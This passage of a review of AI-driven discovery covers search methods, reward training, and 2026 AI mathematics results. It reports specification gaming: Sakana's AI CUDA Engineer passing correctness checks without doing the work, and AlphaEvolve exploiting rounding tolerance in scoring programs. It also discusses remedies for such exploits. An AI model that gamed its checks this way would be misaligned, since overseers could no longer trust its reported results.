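| Ten optimisation contests | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Better on 8 | Better on 8 |
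| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | Equal or better on 2 | Better on 6 |
| Scaffolds for exam questions | 50 to 90 evaluations | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | – |

On the mathematical bounds, the simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many samples at the same time. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, probably with a smaller budget.

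This doesn't make FunSearch's loop pointless. Current models can write a complete numerical search routine in one reply, and Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes. Much of the improvement probably happens inside the program, leaving less for the outer loop to improve.

The choice of search space mattered more than the method. One of the nine problems, from Fourier analysis, asks for a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. Earlier researchers had reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed functions with eight terms instead of four and rescaled the terms to reduce numerical errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about twenty times as large as the one from searching the old space. When the team made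 the search space smaller on three other problems, all the methods' results got worse by similar amounts.

Hints in the prompt can also make one system look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes advice on where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The simple methods did worse with the standard prompt than with the plain one, perhaps because the advice addressed errors that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

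The scaffold task shows that picking the best of many attempts is less reliable when the scores are noisy. Each system had to design a scaffold, a sequence of model calls, for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The team chose the design that scored best on the 2024 questions and tested it on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, but by only about 5% for a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. On the 2025 questions, the hand-written scaffold beat every design the search methods found.

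Chance probably explains much of the extra drop. The team's figures imply that a scaffold's measured accuracy varies by about 2.2 percentage points from luck alone when it is tested on 30 questions, each asked three times. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about five points better than it is. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found one that performed about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

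The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could have decided some of the comparisons. The contest results rely on public tests, which Pelleriti and colleagues found unreliable for the same kind of problem. Independent sampling did badly in the machine-learning competitions, and both simple methods needed an added step there in which the model fixed programs that crashed. A $20 budget was also not enough to match AlphaEvolve on every problem. For the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods got 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402.

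Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, report evidence that search design does matter. Their system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with the same model and budget, which they attribute to how its components work together. But this result doesn't show that it would beat simple sampling, since sequential sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve on most problems.

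Tsoukalas and colleagues provide a better but more expensive test. They took the nine Erdős problems that their full system had solved and gave them to a basic version, in which separate copies of the model each work on a proof and receive Lean's error messages. The basic version also solved all nine. It cost about half as much as the full system on most of them, but two to five times as much on two of the hardest. The basic version still corrects its own errors over many rounds, so it does much more than independent sampling. Because the team compared the two only on problems that the full system had solved, the result doesn't show whether the basic version would have solved others. Smaller models in the same basic setup solved none of the nine.

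Current evidence favours simple methods on easier problems, though elaborate ones may still do better on the hardest. In either case, comparing a new search system with a single attempt by the same model mostly measures the value of making more attempts.

### People fail many times too

Novikov and colleagues open their paper by describing discovery as a long process that includes abandoning unpromising hypotheses. It may therefore seem unfair to count failed attempts against a model, since human discoveries also depend on many failures.

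This is right as far as novelty goes. The 512-point cap set is new to people whether it took one experiment or 140, just as a theorem is still new if its author threw away a hundred drafts. Human success rates may also be lower than they look, because nobody counts the failed attempts. If 500 mathematicians have tried a problem and one solved it, the success rate is 0.2%.

People usually learn from failure, though, while independent samples can't use one another's results. FunSearch's model never changed during the search, and its prompts contained only programs that had run successfully, so it had no information about what had already failed. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, the deleted lines kept coming back, which suggests that newer systems often have the same weakness. AlphaProof Nexus comes closer to human practice, because each copy of the model ends an unsuccessful session by writing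 down lessons for the next one.

Mathematicians also have many bad ideas, but they reject most of them themselves. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a scoring program written by people does most of the rejecting. Many failed attempts don't make a solution less new, but the program's role in rejecting them is a reason not to credit the model alone with finding it.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a claimed discovery much better if the report on it includes the following:

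- Attempts: the number of problems tried (about 4,000 for OpenAI's 372 results), runs per problem and samples per run. The report should also explain what it counts. As *From Solvers to Research* points out, Aletheia's 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs.
- Cost: the total for the whole project, including unsolved problems and abandoned runs, as well as the cost of each success.
- Failures: the problems and runs that produced nothing, so that readers can distinguish a result that turns up in 4 of 140 runs from one that turns up every time.
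- Selection rule: who or what chose the published result, by which score, and whether the researchers fixed the rule in advance. If the score is noisy, the report should give the winner's score on a fresh test, with a margin of error.
- Human contributions: the prompt, the starting program, any hints, and the choice of search space.
- A baseline: the best result from simple sampling with the same model, prompt, scoring program and budget.

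## Does training by reward create new solutions, and when does the reward mislead?

FunSearch kept its best programs but never changed the model that wrote them. Reward training does change the model, so an answer that passes the verifier becomes more likely next time. A common version of this training, called GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a training problem, often eight.
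2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The software calculates how far each reward $r_i$ lies from the group's average μ, in units of the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 0.01% chance of solving a problem will produce a correct answer in only about one of every 1,250 groups of eight.

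This is the basis for the claim that reward training only sharpens a model, making solutions it could already produce more likely. The argument is incomplete because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewards on problems it can solve also change its answers to problems it can't. Only experiments can show whether that change is enough to produce new solutions.

### Ahead on one attempt, behind on many

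Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them.

An example with two problems shows how both can happen:

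| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Trained | 95% | 0% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model is much more reliable on A, but it will never solve B, however many attempts it gets.

On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, many of them in physics, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's narrowed the gap only slightly.

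Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own more typical answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model. That comparison used only two problems, so the curves of success rate over many attempts are much better evidence. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

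### Lucky answers and noisy curves

A base model can also score well over many attempts by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts.

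Guessing explains only part of the pattern. The trained model had little or no advantage on three other tests, although the base model already solved most problems on two of them within a few tries. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 hard school problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the problems. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the test cases.

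The curves are less certain than they look. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether each of nine public models was ahead of its base model with few attempts and behind with many. Only one narrowly passed the statistical test, and none did after a correction for testing nine models. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because unfinished answers counted as wrong. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

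Yang tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and confirmed that two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, starting somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss. In a separate experiment, models trained with four versions of GRPO fell behind the same base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

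The losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reward training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the models Yang examined, 2 to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve were lost like the second one, with the trained model repeating the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning as a start, the trained model usually failed to finish the solution. Other problems of similar difficulty became several times easier, so such losses are the exception among hard problems.

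### New successes hidden by losses

An average over many problems can fall even if the model has learned to solve some new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems dropped out. (Some of the new successes may not have been out of reach before, since a model with a 0.3% success rate fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time.)

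Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training too long on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6%. They argue that once the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 100% and further training can't raise it. This is slightly overstated, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem will occasionally solve it once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

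They then trained the model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. This required a different algorithm from the one above, because GRPO gets no training signal from such a group. Every answer got a negative reward, which made the model's usual mistakes less likely and other answers more likely. On the harder tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A refined version raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, which is three more problems out of 30, but raised it by at most 0.4 points on three larger tests.

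ProRL, a training method from Nvidia, is the best-known case for longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and reported that it solved some tasks the base model never did. Wu and colleagues retested a later ProRL model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. It solved 48 questions that the base model had failed, but failed 175 that the base model had solved.

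Only nine of the 48 gains were in mathematics. On some puzzles, an earlier ProRL model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts tested. On others, training mainly improved reliability. In a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of the questions on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Longer training can therefore add new solutions, though in these tests it lost more solutions than it added.

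Reward training can gain many more solvable problems than it loses in a field where the starting model is weaker. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports training a model to turn descriptions of what a program should do into conditions a computer can check. Within 256 attempts, 33 problems were solvable only after reward training and one only before it. The gap between the two models was still narrowing as attempts increased, so the starting model would probably have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

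### Building new solutions from old skills

A solution can be new to the base model even if every step in it is familiar. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to errors compounding over a chain of reasoning. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 56 million attempts, so the model practically never reaches it. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds about once in 13 attempts, even though training has only improved the individual steps.

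Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can also learn to combine its skills. They taught it functions for changing strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model could then apply combinations it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results, and Yuan and colleagues report that rewards for single functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them.

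*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. On its arithmetic problems, reward training extended two-part chains to longer ones if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples, reward training had no effect, even though the model had each separate skill.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 52718 becomes 27185, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 27185 becomes 57185 (with 9 followed by 0). The models could do each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave some copies a few examples of the operations combined, and rewarded all copies for solving problems that needed two to four operations. Their success rates on the first attempt, before and after reward training, were:

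| Combined examples seen beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma's training records show that it could occasionally combine the operations before it received any rewards. It had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough for it to start learning from rewards, while the two Qwen models had no successes to reward. This probably also explains why the earlier studies disagreed, since whether a model can learn from rewards depends on whether it occasionally combines its skills by chance.

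The difficulty of the training problems matters for the same reason. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Rewards on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't raise pass@128. Rewards on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems as well, by up to 42 percentage points.

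If a model never solves a task, people can reward partial progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks that the base model failed on every attempt but learned to solve after training that first gave partial credit and later rewarded only complete solutions. The trained models still failed when a problem required a different kind of method. Sun and colleagues' models usually failed on such problems too.

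In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the closest look at how a new method forms. They trained a small model on rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The reward depended on reaching the correct final letter within 256 tokens, and on the hardest problems the ordinary steps didn't fit within that limit. During reward training, the model began to merge steps, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". It then solved problems from the two hardest groups within 16 attempts, whereas the base model had solved none in 1,024.

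The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a language model, on simplifying logic circuits. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and no training problem had required. The token limit made these problems artificially hard, and with more tokens the base model might have solved many of them one step at a time. The shortcuts were still new to the base model in practice.

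The claim that reward training only sharpens a model is therefore too strong. It fits ordinary mathematics tests fairly well, because base models already solve most of those problems given enough attempts. But on problems slightly too hard for the base model, reward training can lead to solutions that the base model would almost never produce, usually by combining or compressing skills it already had. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the cleanest experiments use toy problems.

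### Random rewards that raised scores

A higher score doesn't always mean a better model, though the experiments so far assume it does. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a widely used test, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

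Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics. Shao and colleagues think the rewards strengthened habits from pretraining. Training software usually limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and with random rewards this limit tends to favour tokens that were already likely. One of the model's habits was to reason by writing computer code, and answers with such code were more often correct. Their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

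Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test published after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate was zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and on these only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

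The two explanations are compatible, because an update that favours likely tokens would also favour memorised answers. Part of the gain may also come from learning how to present answers rather than from better mathematics. Test programs usually look for the answer inside a box, and Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any box in the response improved the base model's scores on every test they used.

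These results are a good reason to distrust gains measured only with Qwen models on old tests. They don't undermine the experiments on artificial problems, where the researchers controlled what the models had seen. Any study that reports a gain from a new reward could also include a control run with random rewards, which is easy to add.

### Programs that satisfied the scoring code

Rewarding a model for the wrong thing does more harm than rewarding it at random. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote and repeatedly improved programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that the programs ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. Outside users who tested them soon found that some were no faster, and at least one was much slower.

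Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited the evaluation code. A flaw in how that code handled memory let some programs pass the correctness check without doing the required work, so they looked very fast. Because the system selected programs by their score, it favoured those that skipped the work over those that did it quickly. The company apologised, made its tests stricter and said it would revise its paper.

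Georgiev and colleagues met the same difficulty when they ran AlphaEvolve on their 67 mathematical problems. The system was very good at finding weaknesses in the scoring programs, and the researchers had to put considerable effort into closing them. It still matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several cases, and for some problems turned solutions for particular numbers into a general construction.

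One problem was to arrange points so that certain distances were exactly equal. Computers usually store such distances with rounding errors, so the scoring program accepted distances that were almost equal. AlphaEvolve placed many points in almost the same spot, which made the differences between distances small enough for the program to accept. The arrangement got a high score but didn't solve the problem.

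Such flaws mostly arise because a scoring program checks something simpler than what people want. It may allow a small numerical error, test a condition at only some of the points where it must hold, or rely on a value that the candidate can influence. The usual remedies are exact arithmetic, or scores that assume the worst case wherever the program can't verify a result. A second program, written independently and not used in the search, can then recheck the best-scoring candidates.

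Flaws in the scoring program become more dangerous as the search gets longer. If one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw, a person who examines 100 candidates will probably miss it, but a search through a million will find about ten. The search then builds on those candidates because they score highly. An exploit can also look like a discovery, since it is often unusual and beats every earlier result. An unexpectedly large improvement is a reason to check the scoring program before announcing anything.

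Rewards that depend only on the final answer can similarly reinforce flawed reasoning. Late in one of Wen and colleagues' training runs, the model got nearly all of the easier training questions right, but the reasoning behind many of those answers was still flawed. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that trains the model to copy every successful answer in full. With the simpler method, the model also learned invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers, and it kept using them. GRPO made many of these steps less likely because they appeared even more often in failed answers.

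A more direct remedy is to check the steps as well. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct steps in their arithmetic problems reduced this kind of exploitation and improved accuracy. They could do this because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step. Writing proofs in Lean allows a comparable check in research mathematics, but most sciences have no equivalent.

### Rewards for novelty

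Even a perfect verifier doesn't reward a model for finding a different solution. If two methods both earn a reward of 1, training tends to strengthen the one the model already uses more often. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that reward training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on six tests from 38 to 51%, while pass@64 hardly changed. But the variety of first calculations in its correct answers to school problems fell by about two thirds, as measured by entropy, which is low when a few choices dominate.

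One response is to reward novelty directly. In novelty search, a method that Lehman and Stanley describe in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), a candidate x gets a score equal to its average distance from the k most similar earlier candidates:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{distance}(x,y_i).$$

Researchers evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where heading directly towards the exit led into dead ends. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while one that rewarded only reaching new places succeeded in 39 because it didn't get stuck in the dead ends.

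The maze suits this method unusually well because its walls limit where the robot can go, so a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. The number of possible new strings of text has no such limit, and almost all of them are worthless. In chemistry, AddCarbon, which makes trivial changes to known molecules, would earn a reward for producing molecules absent from the training set. A reward for distance from known molecules would exclude these trivial variants but could favour structures that nobody can make.

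Rewarding surprise has a similar weakness. Some systems give an agent a bonus when it can't predict what it will observe next, so that it explores unfamiliar places. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel. Each new picture was unpredictable, so the agent could earn bonuses by watching. It learned to reach the goal much more slowly than it did without the television.

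Combining novelty with quality helps if the reward stays low whenever either is low, as it does with Padmakumar and colleagues' harmonic mean. Developers can also give the novelty bonus only to answers that pass the verifier. This excludes gibberish but not cosmetic changes, so a model could still get the bonus by renaming variables or adding an unnecessary step to a familiar proof.

The novelty bonus also makes a weak verifier more harmful. The first answer to exploit a flaw in the verifier usually looks unlike any earlier answer, so it earns both the reward for correctness and a large bonus. Developers who reward novelty therefore need a more reliable verifier than those who reward only correct answers.

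## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence that models can produce solutions new to people, because Lean can check the proofs and famous problems are unlikely to have been solved before and forgotten. It is harder to determine how original the ideas behind those solutions are.

### The unit distance problem

If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which make 8 such pairs when placed in a row and 12 when placed in a three-by-three grid. A large square grid gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

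In 1946, Paul Erdős found that a finer grid does better. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they differ by five steps in one direction, or by three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 partners instead of four, which gives about 6n pairs. At a spacing of 1/65 they have 36. But a finer grid also needs more points before all these partners fit inside it, so Erdős's best grids gave only about

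$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation, and for 80 years nobody found a better one.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, it constructed n points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. OpenAI (2026) says the company had been testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof.

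### How the counterexample works

Nine mathematicians then published a simpler version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They describe Erdős's grid as a special case of the new construction.

A grid point with coordinates (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i² = −1. When two such numbers are multiplied, so are their distances from zero. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing two factors, with repetition allowed, gives three numbers at distance 5 from zero:

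$$(2+i)^2 = 3+4i,\qquad (2+i)(2-i)=5,\qquad (2-i)^2=3-4i.$$

Dividing them by 5 gives three numbers at distance 1 from the origin. Rotating these three by quarter turns gives the 12 partners in the grid with spacing 1/5.

More partners require more choices of factors. Erdős's grid gets these choices from additional primes, such as 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), but each new prime makes the grid finer. The model's construction instead uses larger and larger number systems, in which the same few primes split into more factors. In the simplified version, which uses an idea from Sawin, the single prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and f can grow without limit. The number of choices grows exponentially with f, while the denominator stays the same.

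In these larger systems, a combination of factors doesn't always correspond to an actual number. The combinations fall into classes, and only the ratio of two combinations in the same class is guaranteed to be a number. Too many classes would cancel the gain. The model avoided this problem by using an infinite class field tower, a sequence of number systems in which the number of classes grows slowly enough. Golod and Shafarevich had developed the theory showing that such towers exist.

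Each number in the larger system has a position in each of f planes. The construction takes all the numbers whose positions lie within a fixed distance of a centre in every plane, then plots their positions in just one plane. In these systems, two numbers that are one unit apart in one plane are one unit apart in all of them, so for most points, many of the points one unit away also lie inside the chosen region.

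Suppose, using invented figures, that the region contains $n = 1000^f$ points and each has $2^f$ partners. Since 2 is about $1000^{0.1}$, each point has about $n^{0.1}$ partners, and the number of pairs grows like $n^{1.1}$. The real gain is much smaller, but it is also a fixed power of $n$, a kind of gain Erdős had thought impossible.

### Was the idea new?

Alon and colleagues found earlier uses of almost every ingredient. Mathematicians had counted numbers at distance 1 in a fixed number system. Others had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had sorted combinations of factors into classes in a similar way, though their argument had to produce only one number and the model's had to produce many. The new step was to let the number system grow in this geometric problem. Alon and colleagues identify the key novelty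 as the two lemmas that make this possible.

They also quote from the model's reasoning, which included the observation that the best arrangements might require algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and the question of whether this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Looking for counterexamples in number fields was not an entirely new idea, but most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to pursue it.

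Several mathematicians who examined the proof were impressed. According to Quanta Magazine, Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, if a human had written it. OpenAI quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt called the proof the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

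Others emphasised how much of the mathematics already existed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed a fairly direct approach, but guessed that such cases are not rare. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed to similar ideas in the literature that the model hadn't credited. She also thought the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

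Her last point is plausible but hard to test, because OpenAI assembled that group after the proof existed, when everyone knew that the conjecture was false and that number theory was relevant. Before then, someone had to doubt the conjecture, choose number theory and work through a long construction with no sign that it would succeed. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, sees this persistence as an advantage of AI systems over mathematicians.

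Other models soon found similar proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions that Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof by Claude Mythos within days. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem in a multi-agent system without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. These repeats suggest that several models could find the idea once given the problem. They are weaker evidence than the first success because the people running them knew that a counterexample existed. Even without internet access, a model could also recall the first proof if its training data included it.

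Quanta Magazine reports that people used techniques related to the method to solve other important problems within a few days. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, later used such techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture. It concerns how many different sums and products you get when you add and multiply every pair of numbers in a set. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The first ten powers of two, starting from 1, give only 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős expected that at least one of the two counts would always grow quickly with the size of the set. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than expected, but the question is still open for whole numbers.

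This reuse is better evidence of a valuable idea than praise in the first week, because other people were able to learn the method and found it useful. Bloom's answer to whether the proof had improved our understanding of discrete geometry was "a moderated yes".

### The October release

The unit distance proof was a single success from a test of undisclosed size. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems and also gave the approximate number of problems the model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected the main figures four days later:

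| | Number | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | – |
| Groups of results released | 372 | 100% |
| Full solutions, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 63% |
| Solutions to special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| Complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | 4% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 1% |
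| Results published with their prompts | 10 | 3% |

The 42% of results with complete Lean proofs are the most reliable part of the release. The main remaining check is whether each formal statement matches the original problem, which nobody had confirmed across the release when Leech and colleagues wrote. This can be easy to check when the statement is short, as with one major result about prime numbers. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's library, so there is little room for a mismatch.

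The other papers deserve more caution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a checking system called OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked in each of 11 of the company's preprints. These preprints are a small part of the release, so the finding doesn't give an overall error rate, and some of the mistakes may be easy to fix. Errors can also spread between papers. The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release.

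OpenAI's figures imply that 9.3% of attempts led to a published result. The rate falls to about 6% if only full solutions count, and to about 4% if only complete Lean proofs do. Even 4% is remarkable for open research problems. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per published result was about $1,100 to $11,000.

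As with the 68 Erdős problems, the average rate is a poor guide to any particular problem. It also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the company had not shared basic information about selection or failure rates. A list with many neglected questions would produce a higher rate than a list of famous ones. OpenAI reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, but the two rates are comparable only if the problems were equally hard. We also can't tell whether the company decided in advance which special cases would count as successes.

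Without a list of the failures, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem are still too hard. Tao had written in September that there was no clear boundary between problems that AI could and couldn't solve, partly because the technology was changing so fast and partly because of this secrecy. A model deserves less credit for an idea if the prompt suggested the strategy, but only ten prompts are public, so readers can't check this for the other 362 results.

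### Known tricks in unexpected places

The most informative early judgement of originality came from Roman Sauer, who recognised his own method in solutions by OpenAI's model. In Proofs and Prompts, Sauer explained that he has long had a trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in a later paper. The model used the trick and both papers in its solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

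Sauer's account supports both sides of the dispute. The trick came from people, and the model evidently took it from their papers. But knowing a trick doesn't tell you where else it will work, and the person who knew this one best had not applied it to these problems. Sauer's account is also more specific than most of the others. For example, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) refers to the clever new ideas in all 372 papers, but he wrote it within three days of the release, before anyone could have absorbed them all.

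### A famous result by an ordinary method?

Opinions differed most over the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a strip where a coordinate called the real part runs from 0 to 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model then proved, in 199 pages, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

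The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a person who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". But Leech and colleagues, assessing the proof's originality, quoted a social media verdict of "nothing much", followed by a question mark.

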